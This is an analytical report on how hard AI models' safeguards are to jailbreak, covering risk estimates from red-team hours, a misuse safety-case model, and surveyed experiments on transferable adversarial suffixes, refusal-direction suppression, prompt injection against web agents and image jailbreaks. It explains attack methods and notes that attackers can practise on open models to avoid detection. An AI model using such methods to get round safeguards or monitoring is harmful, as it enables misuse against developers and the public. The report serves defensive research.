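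For Anthropic's 1,736 hours, the upper limit is about one find per 580 hours. In the earlier test with ten forbidden questions, Anthropic estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours without success, so the limit is about one per 1,000 hours. By the same rule, if a search costing $30,000 finds nothing, the mean discovery cost is probably at least $10,000.

This is a weak guarantee for a popular model. If outsiders search for as many hours after release as the testers did before it, then at the upper limit they would make three finds on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. To be confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the developer would need about 58 hours of testing without a find for every hour that attackers later search. By that standard, 1,736 hours of testing are enough for only about 30 hours of attacks.

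The 95% figure assumes the highest discovery rate that the test leaves plausible, so it is not a forecast. A forecaster would average over all possible rates, which requires a view of how likely each one was before the test. If all rates seemed equally likely, the chance that outsiders succeed in the same number of hours is 50%. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no prior opinion about the rate, it is 29%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and that cautious upper limits may make later predictions and decisions worse. It recommends using whatever is already known, which for a jailbreak could include how long earlier versions of the same safeguards lasted.

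All these calculations assume that later attackers resemble the testers, but they may not. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier two-stage system, participants in its bounty programme found no fully universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The hours spent in the programme could therefore put an upper bound on the discovery rate only for people like its participants.

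The discovery rate may also change. If the testers have used up the easy ideas and the developer has blocked them, the rate will fall and 3/n will be too pessimistic. But attackers may also build on what they learn, which will raise the rate. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who tries many of a system's possible passwords without success, then sells the list of failures, which saves the buyer work. A forum thread about attacks that nearly work could have the same effect.

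Total hours also don't show how long each person searched. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours of continuous study to find, 1,000 testers who each give up after 20 hours will record 20,000 hours without finding it, yet one patient attacker can still find it in a few weeks. One universal jailbreak of an earlier Anthropic system did take its finder 100 hours.

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* looked for signs that ordinary software runs out of vulnerabilities as people find and fix them. The data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery in a given program over long periods. If the rate is constant, a developer following Schechter's procedure could wait a very long time for the reports to stop.

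### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use the effort measured in red-teaming to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some threshold. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer and a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a chatbot's help.

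Experts first write a set of requests that such a person might make. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after a given amount of time. Banning the red-teamers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer adds an estimate of the time they would have lost to each ban to their totals. The result is a curve, τ(r), for the time it takes to evade the safeguards on r requests.

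The next step is to work out what this delay does to a novice's chances. Let g(t) be the chance of success for a novice who spends t days with an unprotected model, and q(t) the chance with a protected one. A novice who makes v requests a day needs r/v days for r requests without safeguards, and τ(r) days more with them. The model assumes that the delay is the only difference, so

q(r/v + τ(r)) = g(r/v).

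In an invented example, a novice who makes five requests a day has a 10% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, reaching the same 10% chance takes 80 days. The safeguards' benefit depends on how long novices persist. If 40% would continue for 20 days but only 4% for 80, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that 10% chance by a factor of ten.

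To calculate the yearly risk, the developer averages over all levels of patience:

m · h · ∫ q(t) f(t) dt,

where m is the number of attempts a year, h is the average damage from a success and f describes how long novices are willing to spend. The developer then subtracts the risk in a world without the chatbot, since some novices would succeed anyway. The difference is the risk that the chatbot adds.

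Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which a shared jailbreak would violate. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may spend months on the first request and almost no time on the rest. For everyone who gets a copy, τ(r) is close to zero from the start, so the protected model becomes as useful to them as an unprotected one.

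In the team's simulation of this case, novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue faster. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because even with unrestricted access to the model a novice needs time to carry out the project. The hypothetical developer commits to fixing a dangerous deployment within one month of seeing the risk rise, or to restricting access if it can't, so it would act in time.

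This is a useful way to decide how fast a developer has to respond, but the three months depend on invented settings and on the assumption that releasing the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. A jailbreak that gets a lot of attention could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the threshold would then come sooner. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

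The developer continues red-teaming after release. Red-teamers search the internet for jailbreaks as an attacker would, and the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. This reuses Schechter's market test for a different purpose. The price now shows what an ordinary user would pay for an attack that someone else has already found, which may be far less than it cost to discover.

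### When other things matter more

Discovery cost doesn't help predict accidents. Littlewood and colleagues left accidental breaches to ordinary reliability methods, because nobody is looking for them and their number depends on normal use. A service that receives a billion messages a day handles 365 billion a year. If it fails on one ordinary message in 100 million, it produces 3,650 accidental failures, more than the 1,000 misuses in the illustrative example even when a jailbreak costs only $100 to find. If it fails on one in a trillion, the expected number of accidents is about 0.4, which is lower than the expected number of misuses even when a jailbreak costs $10 million to find. The harm per failure may differ greatly, because someone who went looking for weapon instructions is more likely to use them than someone who received them by accident.

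The model also assumes that the finder publishes the attack. Suppose 500 people each spend $100 searching, for a total of $50,000, and the mean discovery cost is $1 million. The expected number of finders is then 0.05. If finders publish their jailbreaks, all 500 people can use them, and the expected number of successes is about 49, as in the table. If finders keep their jailbreaks to themselves, each causes only about two successes over the same ten days, and the expected total is 0.1. Publication therefore raises the expected number of successes nearly 500-fold for the same discovery cost.

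Narrow jailbreaks also cause less misuse than the model predicts, even when they are public. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks accordingly scores breadth separately from discoverability, and a technique gets no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. One capable group can still do great damage with a secret attack. For such a group, having the resources to find an attack matters more than how widely the attack has circulated.

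Fast repair can matter more than discovery cost. In the illustrative table, raising the cost of breaking a model from $100 to $10,000 would prevent seven of the 1,000 misuses, while shortening the exposure window from ten days to one would prevent 900. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wanted universal jailbreaks to be "very expensive to produce" and also used monitoring to shut down any that succeeded.

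However, the table counts only one discovery. A repair may block one jailbreak and leave others for people to find. Suppose the same $50,000 is spread evenly over a year, and people start searching again whenever the developer blocks the current jailbreak. With b for the amount they spend per day while searching, the next discovery takes C/b days on average, so a working jailbreak is available for a long-run share of the time equal to

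w / (w + C/b).

With the other numbers unchanged, this gives the following yearly totals:

| Mean discovery cost C | Successes a year, ten-day window | Successes a year, one-day window |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 34,000 | 21,000 |
| $10,000 | 4,400 | 490 |
| $10 million | 5 | 0.5 |

When a jailbreak costs $100 to discover, someone finds a replacement in less than a day, so repairing ten times faster prevents only about 38% of the misuse. Raising the discovery cost to $10,000 prevents 87%, although the same increase made almost no difference in the single-discovery table. Once jailbreaks are expensive to discover, each repair is followed by a long period of safety, and repairing ten times faster cuts misuse almost tenfold. The value of a quick repair therefore depends on whether it removes a whole family of attacks or only the posted text.

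A cost estimate can also go out of date. If, hypothetically, better tools halved the discovery cost every six months, a jailbreak that costs $10 million to find today would cost $625,000 in two years. With $50,000 of search spending, the expected number of successes in the single-discovery model would rise from 5 to 77, even if the developer had changed nothing. Even when it is new, an estimate depends on the attacker's tools and skills. FAR.AI's prices apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and that some successful attacks used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

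An attacker may not have to search for a jailbreak on the model they want to break. Littlewood and colleagues counted anything an attacker learns by practising on a different system as part of the attacker's effort. If a jailbreak found on a poorly protected model also works on a well-protected one, the second model's discovery cost is no higher than the effort of finding that jailbreak on the first, and the developer's own red-teaming may never find it.

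## Experiments on carrying an attack over to other requests and models

Researchers have measured how often an attack found on one model also works on another, and have found rates from zero to 100%. Some of this variation comes from real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers chose which attacks to report and what they counted as a success.

### One string for many requests

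The best-known experiment is the 2023 attack on commercial chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a suffix, a string of text that goes after a request. They searched on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and scored each candidate suffix s by its average loss:

L(s) = average over i and j of −ln Pⱼ(yᵢ | qᵢ, s).

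Here qᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is an opening line that agrees to it, and Pⱼ is the probability that model j assigns to that opening given the request and the suffix. The loss is low when the models are likely to produce these openings. A suffix that works for only one request has a high loss on the others, so averaging over requests favours universal suffixes. The team also averaged over several models to favour suffixes that transfer between models.

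The researchers used 25 requests to search for suffixes and kept others back for testing. The suffixes worked almost as well on the unseen requests as on those used in the search. One made for Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers, worked on 98% of the unseen requests. One made for Meta's Llama 2 worked on 84% of the unseen requests and 88% of those used in the search.

To test transfer, the team made two suffixes on Vicuna alone and a third on Vicuna together with another open chatbot, Guanaco. They then sent 388 further requests to five commercial models. The middle column below gives the results for the third suffix.

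| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Somebody who copies a single suffix from a forum would get a rate like those in the middle column. The last column counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or a fourth that joined them together. PaLM 2's rates are also higher because its replies varied and the team counted a success if any of several replies complied. The paper's introduction reports "up to 84%" for the two GPT models, which is far above the rate for one suffix on GPT-4.

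Zou and colleagues noticed that the newer models were harder to attack, but they suspected that their choice of source model partly explained this. Vicuna's weaknesses may have resembled ChatGPT's because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses.

These rates are out of date. The team warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and the companies have since replaced all five models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports newer results for the same attack method. A single try still succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.

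### Picking the best of fifty

Making a universal suffix does not require averaging over many requests. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) made 50 suffixes, each for one request on one open model, and then tried every suffix on every request. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were universal, but those were very effective. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were made for, while the best suffix worked on 88% of all 50 requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

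A shared suffix can beat one made for a particular request only if the search for the individual suffix missed the best possible one. The searches must therefore often end far from the best suffix, and an attacker who runs many of them and keeps the best result benefits from chance differences between them.

Huang and colleagues then changed the objective so that the search also suppressed an internal signal that accompanies refusals. They used a small Llama 3 model to generate a new set of suffixes and picked the one that did best on the original 50 requests. They then tested that suffix on commercial models that had not been used in any search, with 50 new requests and one attempt at each. It succeeded on 76% of the requests with GPT-4o and 86% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the rates were 48% for o1-preview, 54%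 for o1-mini and 66% for o3-mini.

An answer counted as a success if Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labelled it unsafe, whether or not its instructions would work. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 50 requests. The 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 86% for GPT-4o and 35% to 61% for o1-preview. The search that produced the 76% figure started from a human-written prompt. The fully automatic version of the attack reached 22% on GPT-4o.

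The suffix was less effective on requests of a different kind. When the team tested it on 200 requests from another collection, with the same classifier as judge, its success rate fell from 76% to 44% on GPT-4o and from 54% to 36% on o1-mini. It still worked on a wide range of requests, but the higher rates partly reflect the similarity between the first two sets of requests.

The o1 models also had a filter that rejected some inputs before they reached the model. On o1-mini, the best suffix got 48 of the 50 requests past the filter, and the model then refused 21 of those. The filter added little protection in this test, though it may not have been comparable to the safety classifiers that developers now use.

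### Models that resisted transfer

A year earlier, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) had tried the 2023 method on 13 open models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They made three suffixes for each combination of source models and measured how much the suffixes raised the share of requests that a model answered harmfully, compared with using no suffix. For three of the models (versions of Starling, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2), the average increase was zero. Suffixes made for the smaller Llama 2 failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Even the suffixes made for the larger Llama 2 raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average.

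Meade and colleagues used "universal" in their original title to mean working across models, which this report calls transfer. They found plenty of universality in this report's sense, which is working across requests. On several of the weaker models, a suffix that worked on the 25 requests used in the search also worked on new requests from other domains. When they published the paper in a journal in 2025, they changed the title and described the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

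The models that resisted had all gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the vulnerable models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. To test this link more directly, Meade and colleagues took the raw version of Llama 2, before any safety training, and fine-tuned copies of it on several sets of safe examples. One copy learned from the answers of Meta's finished Llama 2 chatbot.

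That copy, DistilLlama2, had learned to refuse harmful requests but not to withstand an attack, which shows how ordinary failure rates can mislead. Across five sets of plainly harmful requests, it gave a harmful answer 0.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Starling, one of the preference-trained models. But the suffix search broke DistilLlama2 within a few steps, while it made only slow and uneven progress against Starling.

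Preference optimisation can't fully explain resistance to transfer. One fine-tuned model, OpenChat, also resisted it, while transferred attacks worked on GPT-3.5 in 2023 even though it had gone through preference training. Meade and colleagues reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The finished Llama 2 chatbot also differs from the fine-tuned copies in how much safety training it received, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

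The disagreement with Huang and colleagues is smaller than the two titles suggest, because one team averaged over three suffixes and the other picked the best of 50. Suppose 5% of suffixes are universal. Three random suffixes will then include no universal one 86% of the time, while 50 will include at least one 92% of the time. Both teams could therefore be sampling from the same pool. Meade and colleagues claimed only that the 2023 method doesn't find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist. They also argued that their searches, which ran for up to 24 hours each, needed more computing power than an average attacker has. But if attackers share a suffix, only one of them has to run the search.

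The two teams agree on the Llama models. Even when Huang and colleagues picked the best of 50 ordinary suffixes from another open model, that suffix worked on at most 4% of requests to Llama 2 and 2% of requests to Llama 3. The same procedure reached 80% to 100% on Vicuna. A larger search therefore helped a great deal against Vicuna but hardly at all against the Llama models.

### Hidden instructions for web agents

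A web agent is a language model that operates a browser for its user. Attackers can plant instructions in the pages it reads, for example in a product review or a calendar entry, to divert it from its task. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user asks for nothing forbidden, but transfer still matters because one planted text can reach many different agents.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses copies of six popular websites from another team's test environment. It combines 18 everyday tasks with 35 planted texts to make 630 test cases, and tests six models on all of them. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link. Attacks succeeded in 13% of cases against GPT-5 and 43% against DeepSeek-R1.

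They then calculated what percentage of the cases that had worked on one model had also worked on another. Each row below starts with the model on which the cases worked, followed by its overall attack success rate in brackets. The last column is the average across the row.

| Worked on | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
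| GPT-5 (13%) | – | 90.0 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 73.8 | 82.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (17%) | 56.7 | 77.9 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | – | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (20%) | 56.2 | – | 71.9 | 69.5 | 83.6 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (27%) | 38.0 | 52.0 | 67.3 | – | 76.0 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (30%) | 32.8 | 47.9 | – | 59.9 | 76.0 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (43%) | 26.0 | 39.2 | 53.5 | 47.6 | – | 29.3 | 39.1 |

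Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks on the most robust model transfer best, so an attacker could develop them there and expect them to work on weaker agents. The numbers support this, but the asymmetry itself is mostly arithmetic. The transfer rate from model A to model B is

(cases that worked on both) / (cases that worked on A).

The transfer rate between two models has the same numerator in both directions, the number of cases that work on both. Attacks succeeded in 80 cases on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1, and about 71 cases worked on both. The transfer rate is therefore 89% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 (71/80) but 26% in the other direction (71/273). Whenever two models share some weaknesses, the one with fewer weaknesses will appear to be the better source of attacks. In the table, the average transfer rate falls as the source model's own attack success rate rises, without exception.

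A low attack success rate need not come from good defences. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5, so it may have avoided some attacks only because it failed to carry out the task. The few attacks that succeeded against it still transferred at a rate of 70%.

The size of the overlap is more informative than the asymmetry. If the weaknesses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were unrelated, about 35 cases would have worked on both. The actual number was twice that, and GPT-5 resisted nearly all the cases that DeepSeek-R1 resisted. A published attack that works on the best-defended agent will probably work on the others too.

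An attacker who wants to break GPT-5 benefits somewhat from practising on DeepSeek-R1. A case picked at random from the 630 works on GPT-5 about one time in eight, while a case that has already worked on DeepSeek-R1 works about one time in four. This halves the number of attempts on GPT-5, where OpenAI might notice them. Collecting enough candidates takes about nine attempts on DeepSeek-R1, so the total effort rises, but the attacker can make those attempts privately because DeepSeek-R1 is an open model.

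Nobody optimised these texts against a particular model, and attacks tuned to GPT-5 might transfer less well. Some of the overlap may also come from pages and buttons that mislead every agent, whatever the planted text says. Of GPT-5's 80 failures, 77 involved a button and only three a link, although the test cases alternated between the two.

### What a reported rate depends on

One set of results can yield very different success rates. Huang and colleagues tried 50 suffixes on each of 50 requests to o1-mini, and 538 of the 2,500 attempts succeeded, so the average suffix worked 22% of the time. The suffix they had picked in advance worked 54% of the time, and at least one of the 50 suffixes worked for 88% of the requests. A developer could accurately quote the 22% and an attacker the 88%, but the 54% is the most relevant to a shared attack, because people pass on the attack that works best.

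Averaging success rates over a large pool of suffixes can make a model look robust even when one of them is a universal attack. When the team tested all its candidate suffixes on Llama 2, the average suffix worked on fewer than 3% of requests, but the best worked on 88%.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Early studies often checked the answer for set phrases, which Huang and colleagues say tends to overstate success. They scored their own attack on the 200 extra requests with two classifiers. On GPT-4o, the first gave a success rate of 44% and the second 56%. On GPT-4, the first gave 32% and the second 26%, so no simple correction would convert one judge's figures into the other's.

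Disagreements between judges can be much larger. In Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, five models from different companies re-examined 6,840 apparent jailbreaks. The most lenient judged 66.5% of the answers harmful and the strictest 20.0%. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. For one attack on Claude Opus 4.8, this rule rejected about five in six of the successes the original scorer had reported.

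Some models answer harmful requests without any attack, so an attack's success rate has to be compared with a baseline. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests an image meant to make a model comply with any request it accompanies. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests without any attack and 26% with the image. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 30% without any attack and 20% with the image. The image therefore had almost no effect on GPT-5 and seems to have made Claude less likely to give harmful answers.

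The choice of requests can also make an attack look more universal than it is, because some requests are versions of one another. Meade and colleagues point out that 25 of the requests in the 2023 collection contain the word "bomb". The standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts can also affect the results. When Huang and colleagues left these out, the success rate of one older attack rose from 0% to 32%.

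An average success rate across target models depends on which models the researchers include. *JailBound* (2026) reports attacks made on one open Qwen model and transferred to 18 others. They succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. A study that tested only Gemini 3 Pro would have reported a rate nearly three times as high as one that tested only Claude Opus 4.5.

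### Measurements on recent models

Attacks trained on small open models can still work on large commercial ones. *CoFiBreak* (2026) trained an attack generator against a Llama model with eight billion parameters and replayed the generated conversations, unchanged, on newer models. On Claude Opus 4.6, a single try succeeded 13.2% of the time, and at least one of ten tries succeeded for 52.8% of requests. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 45.3% and 89.9%. If every request had been equally easy to break on Claude, at least one of ten tries would have succeeded for about 76% of requests, so some requests must be much harder than others. These attacks transfer between models, but the generator produces many different conversations instead of one universal text that people could copy and share.

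Franco's study covers more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, through the ordinary API. It includes six fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play, which Franco applied to 7,826 harmful requests. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if a single template had produced all 80, it would have worked on only about 1% of requests, so none of the six is close to universal on these models.

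Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded much more often. The strongest kind succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1, usually within one or two revisions. Fable 5's rate was lower than Opus 4.8's mostly because it more often declined to reply at all. On the prompts that each model answered, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. Adaptive attacks use a new prompt for each request, so their success is weak evidence about whether a universal jailbreak exists.

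A single persuasive rewording worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. Franco used a different model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap. If the rest reflects a real difference between the models, an attack that fails on one version may work on the next, and a developer would have to repeat old tests after every update.

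None of these studies takes an attack that worked on one of the three Claude models and tries it on another, so they don't show how much the models' weaknesses overlap. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't show this either, because it estimates the cost of a universal jailbreak for each model separately. There appears to be no published 2026 experiment testing whether a universal jailbreak that works on one current model with all its safeguards running also works on the others. The high transfer rates for single suffixes come from older models, most of them with little or no filtering around them, and nobody can say with confidence how far those rates would fall against a modern layered system.

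## Experiments on why some attacks transfer and others do not

A jailbreak found on one model threatens others if it exploits something that many models have in common, so a developer who learns of such a jailbreak has good reason to warn competitors. A jailbreak that exploits an accident of one model's training affects only that model.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

To look for shared causes, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models that treat ordinary text similarly are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, they studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A judge model scored every answer from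 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). The average score is the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the jailbreak counts as successful if the highest-scoring answer reaches at least 0.5.

To compare two models, the team used 10,000 harmless prompts. As a model processes a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, and prompts that it treats alike end up with similar lists. For each prompt, the researchers found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models is then

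(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model).

They next checked how well a jailbreak's strength on model A predicts its success on model B. For pairs of jailbreaks where one worked on B and the other didn't, they measured how often the one that worked was also stronger on A. Guessing would give 50%. Predictions tended to be better for more similar models, especially when both had at least 14 billion parameters. Some dissimilar pairs of models also gave good predictions, but no highly similar pair gave poor ones.

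This score measures ranking, not how many jailbreaks transfer. It would be perfect even if only ten of the 10,329 jailbreaks worked on B, as long as those ten were also the strongest on A.

This correlation could have other causes, such as similar safety training within a model family, so Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The overlap between the models rose, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. Attacks optimised against the trained student also transferred better than attacks optimised against the original student.

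The student wasn't trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so a model's harmless answers must carry some information about its weaknesses. This supports the suspicion, from the 2023 suffix experiments, that attacks made on Vicuna worked on ChatGPT because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. It also makes monitoring harder, because an attacker could collect harmless answers without triggering any safety classifier. The experiment shows that imitation makes jailbreaks transfer better, but it doesn't prove that neighbour overlap is the reason. Imitation changes many things about the student at once, and the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on safeguards trained into a model, and recommend adding separate classifiers.

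### The refusal direction

The overall similarity of two models can't explain why one suffix works on many requests and another on none. For that, researchers have looked at what a suffix does to a model's activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a pattern in several open models that they called the refusal direction. It is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations on harmful prompts) − (average activations on harmless prompts).

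Adding the vector v to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Huang and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's models relied on suppressing this kind of signal.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study why suffixes transfer. Most of their analysis concerns universality on a single model. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 combinations per model, for which they measured four quantities:

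- Refusal connectivity is how far the request alone points along v. With a for the activations on the request, it is the product a · v.
- Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that value, a · v − a′ · v, where a′ is the activations with the suffix added.
- Orthogonal shift is the size of the change from a to a′ in all directions other than v.
- Semantic similarity is how close in meaning the new request is to the one the suffix was made for.

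The table shows how much an increase of one standard deviation in each quantity, taken by itself, multiplies the odds that a suffix works on a new request. The multipliers follow from the team's regression coefficients. If a suffix has a 1% chance of working, multiplying the odds by 13 raises that chance to about 12%.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 13 | 18 | 35 | 3.6 |
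| Orthogonal shift | 4.2 | 1.1 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Refusal connectivity | no clear effect | 0.2 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Semantic similarity | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Suffix push was the best single predictor on every model. Similarity in meaning between requests accounted for at most 5% of the variation in success. A suffix made for a request about hacking is therefore not much less likely to work on a request about poison than on another request about hacking.

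When the team put the first three quantities into one statistical model, higher refusal connectivity clearly reduced success on three of the four language models. This makes sense because connectivity minus push is how far the activations still point towards refusal once the suffix is added, so a request with higher connectivity needs a bigger push. The effect of orthogonal shift became small and changed sign on Vicuna and Llama 2. Together with their interactions, the three quantities accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation in success on three language models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

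Ball and colleagues also tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and found that push and connectivity mattered about equally. When they tried Qwen's suffixes on Llama 3.2, too few worked to show any effect. They observe that suffixes from the better-aligned model transfer better. As with the web agents, this may only be because the target was weaker, since Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes.

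A strong correlation between push and success isn't surprising, because a suffix that stops a model from refusing will almost inevitably weaken the signal that accompanies refusal, whatever the cause. So the team also ran two experiments in which they changed these quantities deliberately.

In the first experiment, they had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways and checked whether versions that pointed less towards refusal were easier to jailbreak. Those versions were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which correspond to less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. In the second, they rewarded the suffix search on Llama 3.2 for producing a larger push. The average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at two of them. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised the average rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at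 the best setting and lowered it at three others.

These results suggest that push has some causal effect, but a much smaller one than the correlations alone would imply. Picking the best of six settings also makes the result look stronger than it is. For now, the refusal direction is more useful for explaining why a suffix worked than for producing one that transfers. Outsiders also can't measure the push on a commercial model, because they can't see its activations.

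### Images that break only one model

Many chatbots also accept images, which gives attackers another input to manipulate. A vision-language model typically has an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers both transfer between models, so researchers had reason to expect that image jailbreaks would too.

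*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which the researchers had built themselves. They optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for, including on requests not used in the optimisation. These universal jailbreaks had almost no effect on any other model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside the group.

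The team then tested whether attacks transfer between near-copies of one model, where transfer should be easiest. A Claude model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

- Some copies started from identical components but trained on additional data. An image made for the original raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original.
- An image made for an early version of a model lost its effect as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
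- Images optimised against eight close relatives of the target scored near the maximum on most targets. They still failed on a model whose developers had trained the connector by itself before training it together with the language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues had no precise definition of "highly similar", and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. One explanation they offer for poor transfer is that the optimiser has too many images to choose from. A 20-token suffix allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while an image of the size they used allows about 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so a search can easily find one that exploits only quirks of the eight models it was given.

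### Inputs and internal representations

Gupta and colleagues argue instead that attacks on a model's input can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways. They argue that attacks on the internal representation, which change the activations directly, usually can't transfer because each model encodes the same information differently.

They prove this for a simple case. A network turns an input x into H numbers, φ(x), and combines them using weights w:

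f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network computes the same function, but its internal coordinates are rotated. Any change to x has the same effect on both networks, so an input attack transfers perfectly. If an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal numbers, the effect is w · δ on the first network and w · Qδ on the second, where Q is the rotation.

In two dimensions, let w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 0), so that the attack raises the first network's output by 1. If the second network's coordinates are turned by 90 degrees, its weights are (0, 1), and the same δ has no effect at all. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the fraction of the effect that carries over averages zero, and its typical size is

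√(2 / πH).

With H = 4,096, a common width for models of seven or eight billion parameters, about 1.2% of the effect carries over, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. The chance that even a tenth carries over is less than three in a billion. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict transfer rates.

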